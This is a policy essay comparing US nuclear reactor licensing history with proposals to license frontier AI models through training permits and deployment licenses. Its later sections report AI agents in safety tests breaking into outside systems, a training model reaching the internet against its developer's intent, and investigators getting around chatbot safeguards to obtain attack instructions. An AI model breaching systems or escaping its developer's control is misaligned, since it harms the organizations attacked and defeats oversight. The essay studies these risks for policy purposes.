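The NRC had finished or started 27 rulemakings by the end of August 2026. The ones below matter most for licensing, apart from the cuts to the ACRS. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) and Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026) describe the proposals on very small reactors and environmental reviews.

| Rule | Main change | Latest step |
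|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Optional licensing route that relies more on estimates of risk | In effect since April 2026 |
| Government test data | Companies can reuse results from Energy Department and military reactors | Final on October 22, 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Hearings follow set schedules, usually 18 months for a construction permit | Applies from December 3, 2026 |
| Part 57 | Fast licensing for very small reactors with low accident doses | Proposed; comments closed June 15, 2026 |
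| Environmental reviews | Reviews cover mainly radiological effects | Proposed July 7, 2026 |
| Licensing and siting | Changes to almost every stage of a plant's life | Proposed July 1, 2026 |

The rule on government test data drew nearly 140 separate comments. Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups opposed to nuclear power, argued that it would break several federal laws and lower the safety standard for reactors the government had already approved. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently, and FedScoop reports that the agency added a passage confirming that applicants must meet all the usual requirements. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that guidance for using the rule came out on November 23, the last day the order allowed.

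The licensing and siting proposal is the largest of these and runs to 553 pages. POWER Magazine describes several parts that would change how the two steps work:

- A company could build more of a plant before it has a permit. The NRC would control only work that could affect a part's ability to perform an important safety function, so a company might put up the turbine building first.
- Once the NRC accepted an application for review, some companies could also start on parts that do matter for safety, under a general license that needs no individual approval.
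- A preliminary safety analysis report could contain less detail, as long as the NRC could still make the findings required for a construction permit.
- Holders of combined licenses could make some Tier 1 changes without an exemption, and the NRC could no longer order a change to a certified design just to make plants more alike.

The last of these responds to Vogtle and to the order's instruction to limit the design changes the NRC can demand during construction. It applies to combined licenses and Part 53, so it should not restrict what the NRC can decide at the second step of the traditional procedure.

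Eleven state attorneys general, including those of Illinois and California, asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), they argue that the new definition of construction violates the Atomic Energy Act because the word's ordinary meaning covers most of what the definition would let companies build without a permit. They also object that each company would decide for itself which work counts as construction, and warn that its spending might settle a plant's location before neighbors heard about the plant.

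The states are more worried about the general license, which would be available for a design that the NRC had already approved for repeated use and that was running somewhere in the country. It could cover most of the plant apart from the reactor vessel, the coolant system, and the equipment that controls the reaction and removes heat. The NRC answers that the company would build at its own risk, that the work would not affect the licensing decision, and that the company would need a plan for repairing environmental damage. In the Fermi case, the company and the government told the Supreme Court much the same about spending on the reactor. The states are right that this does not remove the pressure on a regulator, though the risk is smaller for a proven design than for a new one.

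The states had 45 days to comment on the new proposal, and the NRC refused every request for more time. In 2024 it gave the public 120 days to comment on its 211-page proposal for Part 53. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance is more favorable in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* and expects many of the changes to make licensing more efficient. But it wants safeguards to protect public health, and it has asked the NRC to publish the commissioners' votes and what the staff sends them.

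Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said in July that he expected the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. On that schedule, the NRC would miss the order's deadline for the rule that would change reactor licensing most.

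## What did staged expert review catch, and what did it miss?

Review before operation improved the sites, containments and emergency cooling of American reactors, but reviewers paid too little attention to small faults and to the people who would run the plants. The best evidence for both is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the reactor had passed both licensing steps and the ACRS's review. In his history *Three Mile Island*, Walker calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation.

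### Why the record is hard to judge

Serious reactor accidents are so rare that a good record is only weak evidence of safety. In 1975 the American Physical Society finished a year-long study of water-cooled reactors. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1975), the study group called their safety record "excellent" and found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" about accidents.

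At the time, American commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a meltdown. By a standard statistical rule, that record could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly meltdown risk above 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5% per reactor. A hundred reactors with that risk would average more than one meltdown a year. The record was also consistent with the estimate in the government's own risk study, WASH-1400, of about one in 20,000, which is 300 times lower.

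There is also no comparison group, because every private power reactor needed a license. The closest comparison is with the government's own reactors, which didn't need licenses. In January 1961, power surged in SL-1, an Army reactor in Idaho, and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. But SL-1 was a small prototype at a remote site, so the accident can't show how much licensing reduced the risk at private reactors.

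### What happened at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island's second reactor got its construction permit in 1969 and its operating license in February 1978. It had been in commercial service for three months when the accident began. The exhibits in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Deposition of Stephen H. Hanauer* (1979) include the ACRS's 1976 letter on Three Mile Island.

1. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left valves closed in the pipes leading from them. The operators took eight minutes to discover this.
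2. The steam generators now removed less heat, so pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, and the control rods dropped in and stopped the chain reaction.
3. The relief valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. An indicator light went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. The light only showed whether the valve was receiving a signal to open.
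4. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the emergency pumps started automatically. But the water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The operators had learned never to let this tank fill up, so within five minutes they sharply reduced the emergency flow.
5. The reactor kept losing water for more than two hours, and the core overheated. At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a second valve and stopped the leak, too late to save the fuel.

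The core would probably have survived if the operators had not turned down the emergency pumps. Reviewers had spent years asking whether emergency cooling would work, and in this accident it started as designed.

The containment held that afternoon when hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the building and raised the pressure to about half of what the designers had allowed for. Investigators estimated that 13 to 17 curies of iodine-131 escaped from the plant. The AEC's 1962 siting example had assumed 72,000 curies from a reactor about a third as powerful. *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, notes that several studies concluded that the radiation had a negligible effect on people's physical health, though the accident demoralized them.

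### The warnings

Much the same had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On September 24, 1977, a false signal disturbed the water supply to the steam generators, and the relief valve opened. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file on the event, the valve failed to close because a relay was missing from its control circuit. The NRC reports that pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. Here too, the operators saw the pressurizer filling and cut off the emergency water, but they worked out what was wrong and closed the second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the fuel survived.

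Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could have uncovered the core. He wanted the company to tell its customers not to turn off the emergency pumps too soon, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident began. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pressed his concerns about Davis-Besse for more than a year before he got a meeting with two of the commissioners, six days before the accident.

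Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), reached a similar conclusion by analysis. In 1977 he studied very small leaks in Babcock & Wilcox reactors and found that the pressurizer could look full while the core was losing water. Operators might then stop the emergency pumps. He gave his draft to Jesse Ebersole, an ACRS member who had worked at TVA.

Ebersole understood the problem and used the draft to write a question about pressurizer level. But he asked it in the review of Pebble Springs, a proposed Oregon plant that was never built. The committee usually pursued a concern by questioning license applicants, and no one put Ebersole's question to companies already running plants. In January 1978, NRC staff warned other reviewers in a memo that operators might make this mistake, but the agency did not pass the warning to the plants.

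At the public hearing on Three Mile Island's operating license, opponents argued that the plant had inadequate radiation monitoring and emergency planning. The licensing board rejected both claims in December 1977. The accident soon showed that the opponents were right about emergency planning, though better planning would not have prevented the accident.

### Why reviewers looked elsewhere

A design-basis accident is one that the plant must be able to withstand. For emergency cooling, the most important was a sudden break in the largest pipe. This was a demanding test of equipment, and reviewers tended to assume that a plant able to survive a large break could also survive a small one.

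Operators matter much more in a small leak than in a large break, where automatic equipment has to act within seconds, before anyone can interfere. A small leak can last for hours, during which operators have to interpret confusing instruments and may do the wrong thing. WASH-1400 reported in 1975 that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large ones, but the reviews did not change much in response.

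The rules also divided equipment into "safety-related" parts, which got a strict review, and everything else. The relief valve did not count as safety-related because operators could close the second valve behind it, and the second valve did not count because the relief valve was in front of it.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, nobody at the NRC systematically studied the reports that plants had to file when something went wrong. Investigators counted nine earlier occasions when relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The ACRS did review the reports filed from 1976 to 1978, but not until September 1979, six months after the accident, according to an NRC letter.

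### What the investigators concluded

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Kemeny and seven other members presented their findings to Congress at a joint hearing on October 31, 1979, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Report of the President's Commission on the Three Mile Island Accident* (1979). The NRC also hired a law firm led by Mitchell Rogovin for an independent inquiry, which reported in January 1980. The GAO found the investigations generally consistent.

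The Kemeny commission concluded that, given the problems it had found, an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable." It criticized the NRC for concentrating on licensing and neglecting operating plants, and thought that calling a problem generic could be a convenient way to put off a difficult decision. Rogovin's group similarly blamed management more than equipment.

Both groups thought plants should still be reviewed before they ran. The Kemeny commission wanted the NRC to settle safety questions before companies spent heavily on construction, and to set a deadline for any question left open. It also suggested holding a single hearing for both licenses when the design was complete enough, which anticipated the combined license.

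The commission described the ACRS as the only body independent of the NRC's staff that regularly reviewed safety questions. But the members worked part-time, had few staff of their own, and relied on the NRC's staff to follow up on their concerns. The commission recommended:

- keeping the members part-time to protect their independence, but giving them more staff;
- letting the committee choose which license applications to review;
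- allowing it to take part in hearings and demand a formal response from the agency;
- allowing it to start the process of writing a new regulation.

Congress kept the compulsory reviews. In 1981 the NRC gave the committee the right to a response within 90 days, a weaker version of the last power. The November 2026 rule would remove that right.

The larger changes concerned plants in operation. The NRC required better training, clearer emergency instructions and instruments that showed the actual position of relief valves. It put resident inspectors at every operating plant and created an office to study operating experience, with Michelson as its first director. He also advised the ACRS, and an NRC transcript lists him as a consultant at a meeting on how companies modeled small leaks. Reactor owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and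 shares what they learn. The Kemeny commission had also wanted to replace the five NRC commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more authority, a plan the GAO endorsed.

### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, four years before Three Mile Island, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around some cables. The flame ignited the foam sealing the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables.

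Lochbaum (2016) reports in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the first reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems and the second lost most of them. The fire damaged cables for both the plant's safety equipment and the backups for that equipment. Operators used pumps meant for other jobs to keep the fuel covered.

Reviewers could have found this weakness in the drawings, which makes Browns Ferry in some ways a worse failure of review than Three Mile Island. They also had a rule to apply, since the AEC had adopted its first fire protection regulation in February 1971, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest*. The AEC licensed both reactors after that. But the rule stated broad goals, such as making fires less likely, and left much to judgment. The ACRS added fire protection to its list of generic issues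 only in 1975 or early 1976.

The NRC's response was more thorough. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) proposed changes for existing plants, future plants and the regulator itself. Before the reactors restarted, NRC staff compared the plant with these recommendations, and the ACRS told the NRC to check that TVA's fire training plans were adequate. The NRC adopted detailed fire rules in 1980. But fire remained a serious hazard. Power Magazine's *Fire Safety Again Tops Nuclear Agenda*, written after several fires at a South Carolina plant in 2010, reports an NRC calculation that fire accounts for half of all reactor risk.

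### An early warning about containments

At Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island, reviewers missed a problem or failed to pass on a warning about it. A senior AEC official identified a possible weakness in pressure-suppression containments and proposed a solution, but the agency had already approved too many of these containments.

Most containments are large, strong buildings with enough space to hold the steam from a broken pipe. A pressure-suppression containment sends the steam through a pool of water or a bed of ice, which condenses it, so the building can be smaller and cheaper. But if the steam bypasses the water or ice, for example through a valve stuck open, the pressure may rise too high.

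On September 20, 1972, Stephen Hanauer, a former ACRS chairman who had become a senior AEC safety adviser, argued that the disadvantages of pressure-suppression containment outweighed its advantages. In *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1972) recommended that the AEC discourage the design and, about two years after adopting that policy, stop accepting it in new applications for construction permits.

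Joseph Hendrie, another former ACRS chairman who went on to head the NRC, replied five days later. He agreed that ordinary containments had the advantage of simplicity. But Hendrie (1972) wrote that the AEC's reviewers and the ACRS had accepted the other kind for so long that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power." He added that a reversal would call into question plants already running and might make it impossible to license others under review.

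Hendrie's concern about disruption was reasonable, but it did not answer Hanauer's technical argument. Douglas had feared pressure from a company's investment, whereas here the pressure came from the AEC's own earlier approvals and applied to every plant with the same kind of containment.

The NRC later dealt with some of the weaknesses. After Three Mile Island showed how much hydrogen an accident could produce, it required plants with the smallest of these containments to fill them with nitrogen to keep hydrogen from burning. In 1989 it asked owners of the oldest type, the Mark I, to install stronger vents.

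In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors with Mark I containments melted down. Hydrogen leaked from the containments and exploded in the surrounding buildings. When the 1972 memos returned to the news that month, the Union of Concerned Scientists counted 23 Mark I reactors in the United States. Another 12 boiling-water reactors had later pressure-suppression designs, and nine reactors of a different type used ice to suppress pressure. In 2012 the NRC ordered more reliable vents at plants with Mark I and similar Mark II containments.

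Fukushima only partly vindicates Hanauer. A larger building would have taken longer to reach a dangerous pressure, but days without cooling could have threatened any containment. His main concern, steam bypassing the water after a pipe break, did not cause the disaster.

### What review improved

The successes are harder to see, because when a reactor is not built at a bad site, no one learns whether it would have had an accident there. The AEC's reviewers kept a large reactor out of Queens, and the ACRS won stronger emergency cooling at Dresden and Indian Point and a better containment at Piqua. Some companies might have made these changes anyway, but several had resisted them.

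The AEC's staff and the ACRS sometimes disagreed about a site. In the early 1960s Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to build a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, about a thousand feet from the San Andreas Fault zone. Workers digging the foundation found another fault running through it. In October 1964 the ACRS thought the company could still build a safe plant there, but the staff called the site unsuitable. The company withdrew within days. If the ACRS had been the only reviewer, the plant might have gone ahead.

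A requirement meant to improve safety could also create a hazard. In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, and two of its fuel assemblies partly melted. By most accounts, the builders had added the zirconium late in the project to satisfy the ACRS's concern about a meltdown. Brooks had warned in 1956 that trivial details could cause surprises.

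### Review before operation and inspection during it

The record supports reviewing the site and the containment before construction, while the company can still change them. But the operators at Davis-Besse learned more about the stuck valve in 21 minutes than the reviewers of either plant had learned in years, so the record doesn't support relying on that early review to predict how a plant will behave once people are running it.

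Reports from running plants also help estimate the risk of rare accidents. In 1982 researchers working for the NRC used near misses from 1969 to 1979 to estimate the chance of severe core damage. They put it at between 1.7 and 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor per year, at least 30 times the WASH-1400 estimate for a meltdown. The industry thought this was too high, and plants had already begun fixing some of the faults. Even so, the estimate drew on far more evidence than a count of actual meltdowns.

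But inspection can also fail, and Davis-Besse had two more failures after the NRC expanded its inspections. On June 9, 1985, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005) cites an NRC estimate that the core could have started to lose its water cover in 37 minutes if the operators had not restored the flow.

In 2001 the NRC's staff suspected that the lid of the plant's reactor vessel might be cracked and drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected to the cost of an early shutdown, and the agency let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only the thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure.

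## Who wants to license frontier AI, and what exists now?

No American law requires a company to get a license before it trains or releases an AI model. The federal government reviews some of the most capable models before release, but it calls the program voluntary and has not published the rules. Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from mandatory audits to a ban on the most advanced systems, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

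### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It requires federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." The agencies must also design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

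The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. It also sets no standard for when a covered model is safe enough to release. The NRC, by contrast, must find reasonable assurance of safety before a reactor can run.

### The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

Later that month, the government restricted two models anyway. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, described both restrictions in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. The administration revoked public access to Fable 5, the newest model from the AI company Anthropic, because of security fears. It then appeared to have asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. Ball noted that his essay was not a view of OpenAI, "official or unofficial."

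Ball called the result a de facto licensing regime. Its main problem, he wrote, was that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to get approval. He expected the government to refuse every request for a general release until somebody wrote a standard.

The legal power the government used is unclear. It can't have been the executive order, which only invites companies to take part. A request needs no legal authority, but a company may find it hard to refuse one from a government that can cancel its contracts. According to Mondaq, the president told national security agencies in a June 5 memorandum to end contracts with companies that had repeatedly acted against the administration's policies.

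The terms the government set for a wider release of either model are also unclear. The AEC kept reactors out of cities in a similar way, by telling companies privately that it would not support an urban site. But Con Edison had filed a formal application for its reactor in Queens and could have insisted on a decision. An AI company has no such application to file, so it has no formal refusal to challenge.

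### The unpublished framework

In late July, when the voluntary framework was nearly finished, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that people still did not know how the review would work, which models it would cover, or whether it was really voluntary. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). On October 13, Conner (2026) was still calling it a de facto licensing system and asking which models it covered in *The Many Open Questions*.

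The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. It says the program is mainly useful for giving the government early warning of new cyber abilities, which the government would reasonably want to keep private. It also doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't explain why the government can't publish the procedure. The ACRS closes parts of its meetings to protect trade secrets and still publishes its conclusions.

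Other federal measures are voluntary too. On October 16, three agencies published ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. One practice, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, is to assess the risks before a training run and start only when the organization's leaders are satisfied. This is a kind of hold point, but the company itself decides when to proceed.

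### What state laws require

Binding rules come from the states. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, lists the main ones:

- California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.
- Connecticut requires internal channels for reporting risks and protects whistleblowers.

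None of these is described as a license.

### Bills that would require review before release

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, planned a bill that would have required a "license to deploy" high-risk models. A new agency would probably have issued the licenses. OpenAI and Microsoft supported the approach, according to Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023).

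The two senators introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would make developers submit their largest models to the Department of Energy for testing and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of the training run, not the model's danger. As training methods improve, developers may be able to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

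Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says that developers would need the department's approval before deployment and would face a fine of $1 million a day for skipping the process. Biometric Update says only that they would have to comply with the program. If compliance is enough, a developer could have its model tested, get alarming results and still release it.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, is closer to a license. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and again after substantial changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review,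 extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

If the government missed its deadline, though, the developer could release the model. By contrast, when the NRC runs late on a reactor license, it may collect less in fees, but the company still can't run the reactor. The Gottheimer rule would protect developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

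Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in January, told NHPR that AI companies should not release new models until they prove that their safeguards stop people from planning terrorist attacks (*Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities*, 2026). At her request, four undercover GAO investigators tried to get around the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. She said they got detailed instructions for an attack from each chatbot within about 12 hours.

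Some Democrats prefer a federal charter like a bank's, according to *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* in the National Law Review. Such a charter would license the company rather than each model.

### Audits without approval

The best-known bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would not require frontier models to be licensed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organizations. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the government would license those organizations.

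The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026). A developer could therefore go ahead unless the government objected, whereas under licensing it would have to wait for approval. This makes a large difference when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because under licensing the uncertainty would favor the regulator rather than the developer.

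Anthropic has drafted a bill that would make it even harder for the government to intervene. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. This would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the government might struggle to prove a risk of that size before any harm occurred.

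### Examiners inside the companies

Auditors whom a company chooses and pays have a reason to keep it happy. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The article also reports that a four-person panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom said California should license auditors, consider assigning them to companies, and let officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Newsom released the recommendations in November, and the legislature has yet to act on them.

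*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from the same month, would use federal employees instead. It asks for three things:

- a public scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards at each level, within six months;
- independent federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models;
- stricter testing and disclosure for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, with possible civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks.

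The paper models its scale on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Engineers can calculate how much radioactive material a reactor contains, as the AEC did for its siting rule, but there is no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. The paper acknowledges that AI has no comparable scale yet.

The paper's proposed examiners would be more like the NRC's resident inspectors than the agency's licensing staff. They would check safeguards while a company built a model. The paper does not ask for a general license or say that examiners could block a release.

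### Bans and pauses

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than licensing. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, according to Crowell & Moring, bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until Congress set up a federal agency to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could later lead to licensing, because the new agency would need some way to decide which work could resume.

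### The votes in the new Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans to pass one. But the administration opposes binding AI safety rules, and *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) notes that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override one.

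Democrats are divided on licensing too. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build new models and to leave stricter state laws in force, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Mandatory audits and incident reports therefore look more likely than licensing before Trump's term ends in 2029, though a serious accident could change this quickly.

### The case for licensing

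The strongest reason to review a model before release is that some harms can't be remedied afterward. A court can order a company to pay for damage, but it can't compensate people who have died, and the damage may exceed what the company can pay.

Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $200 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $200 million. If further testing would remove the risk for $500 million, it would cost less than the damage it is expected to prevent. A license could require that testing even though it would cost the company more than the company expects to save.

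Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when it capped reactor companies' liability and required expert review in the same law.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of several competitors agreed with him. A licensing requirement would bind all their companies at once. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate that voluntary promises of transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked for such standards and independent audits, which a government could adopt with or without licensing.

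### The case against licensing

A 2023 Reason article argues that licensing favors large companies, which can afford the paperwork and influence the requirements. Startups might sell themselves to a larger competitor instead of applying. Many current proposals try to avoid this by covering only the largest developers. For example, according to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework applies to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This protects small startups, but a growing company would become subject to the rules just as it became able to compete with the leaders.

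A government could also use licenses to punish companies it dislikes or reward its friends. Ball called the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI." He worries that restricting access would concentrate power among people who already have it, including those in government. The firing of an NRC commissioner and the pressure on the agency to "rubber stamp" designs support this concern.

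But the June restrictions happened without a licensing law. A law with published standards, deadlines and a right to appeal could limit political misuse better than private requests do. Ball himself compares the situation to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement.

The lack of agreed standards is a harder problem. Ball argues that companies can learn how to make models safe only by releasing them cautiously and seeing how people use them. In the AEC's early years, Edward Teller argued against learning about reactor safety this way, because one accident could destroy a city. Operating experience did reveal faults that reactor reviewers had missed, but it is a reasonable way to learn only if the first mistakes are small enough to survive. Supporters and opponents of licensing probably disagree mainly about whether the first mistakes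 with frontier models would be that small.

Critics can also point to the NRC as a warning about delay. Ball says developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model stays ahead for six months, a 30-day review uses a sixth of that time and a 60-day review a third. An 18-month review, the limit Trump set for new reactors, would last three times as long as the lead. American competitors would have to wait too, which reduces the loss, but foreign ones would not. In WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument against a moratorium, saying the United States would "lose our edge to China."

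## What would a two-step license for an AI model look like?

A developer would need a training permit before starting a large training run and a deployment license before anyone used the finished model. The regulator would base the permit on a plan and a forecast, and the license on tests of the model itself. The biggest difference from reactor licensing would be that, before granting the permit, the regulator would have to judge whether the training itself was safe, because a model can do damage before it is finished, whereas an unfinished reactor holds no fission products.

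Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to this on November 30, 2026. He wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before they use a model internally and before they sell it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he would also block training or deployment past certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match.

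OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The proposal did not settle who would enforce this or what governments would do, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Why a license to release would come too late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for safety broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages and 700 of them coordinated the attack. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude model had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed a similar incident. Another OpenAI model got into an Australian health system database, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

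On September 20, a research model that OpenAI was training reached the internet, though the company had meant to keep it offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, says the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

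A license that applied only to release would not have governed these tests and training runs. It also would not protect the weights before release, and a thief can use them as soon as they exist. Several of the incidents happened during testing, so a training permit would have to cover tests too.

### What the regulator would have to find

A reactor company can get a construction permit with safety questions still open if it explains how and when it will answer them. For a training permit, the regulator could make four similar findings:

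- The developer has described the run, including the most computation it will use, the tools the model will have, and the dangerous abilities the model might gain.
- The developer has listed what it doesn't know yet and the hold point by which it will find out.
- If a safeguard still needs research, the developer has a program that should finish before the model is capable enough to need that safeguard.
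- There is reasonable assurance that the developer can train, store and test the model without undue risk to the public, even if the model turns out more capable than expected.

The deadline for research would be stricter than for a reactor. TerraPower can leave questions about its reactor's containment open during construction because it will not have loaded any fuel. An AI developer would need working containment before it had a model that might escape.

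For a deployment license, the regulator could find that:

- the developer trained the model as the permit required and has explained any differences;
- tests show what the finished model can do, including with its safeguards switched off, since a thief might run it that way;
- there is reasonable assurance that the safeguards will work for the proposed users and uses;
- the developer has the staff and money to monitor the model, report incidents and withdraw it if necessary.

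Companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it, often giving it access to their own code and computers. The regulator could treat this internal use like low-power testing of a reactor and allow it under a limited license. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, but the regulator could use the same stages.

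Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei wants to add a delay of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. Amodei compares this delay to a control rod.

### Can anyone predict what a model will be able to do?

Developers can predict a model's general ability fairly well, but not its dangerous abilities. One common measure of general ability is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

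perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

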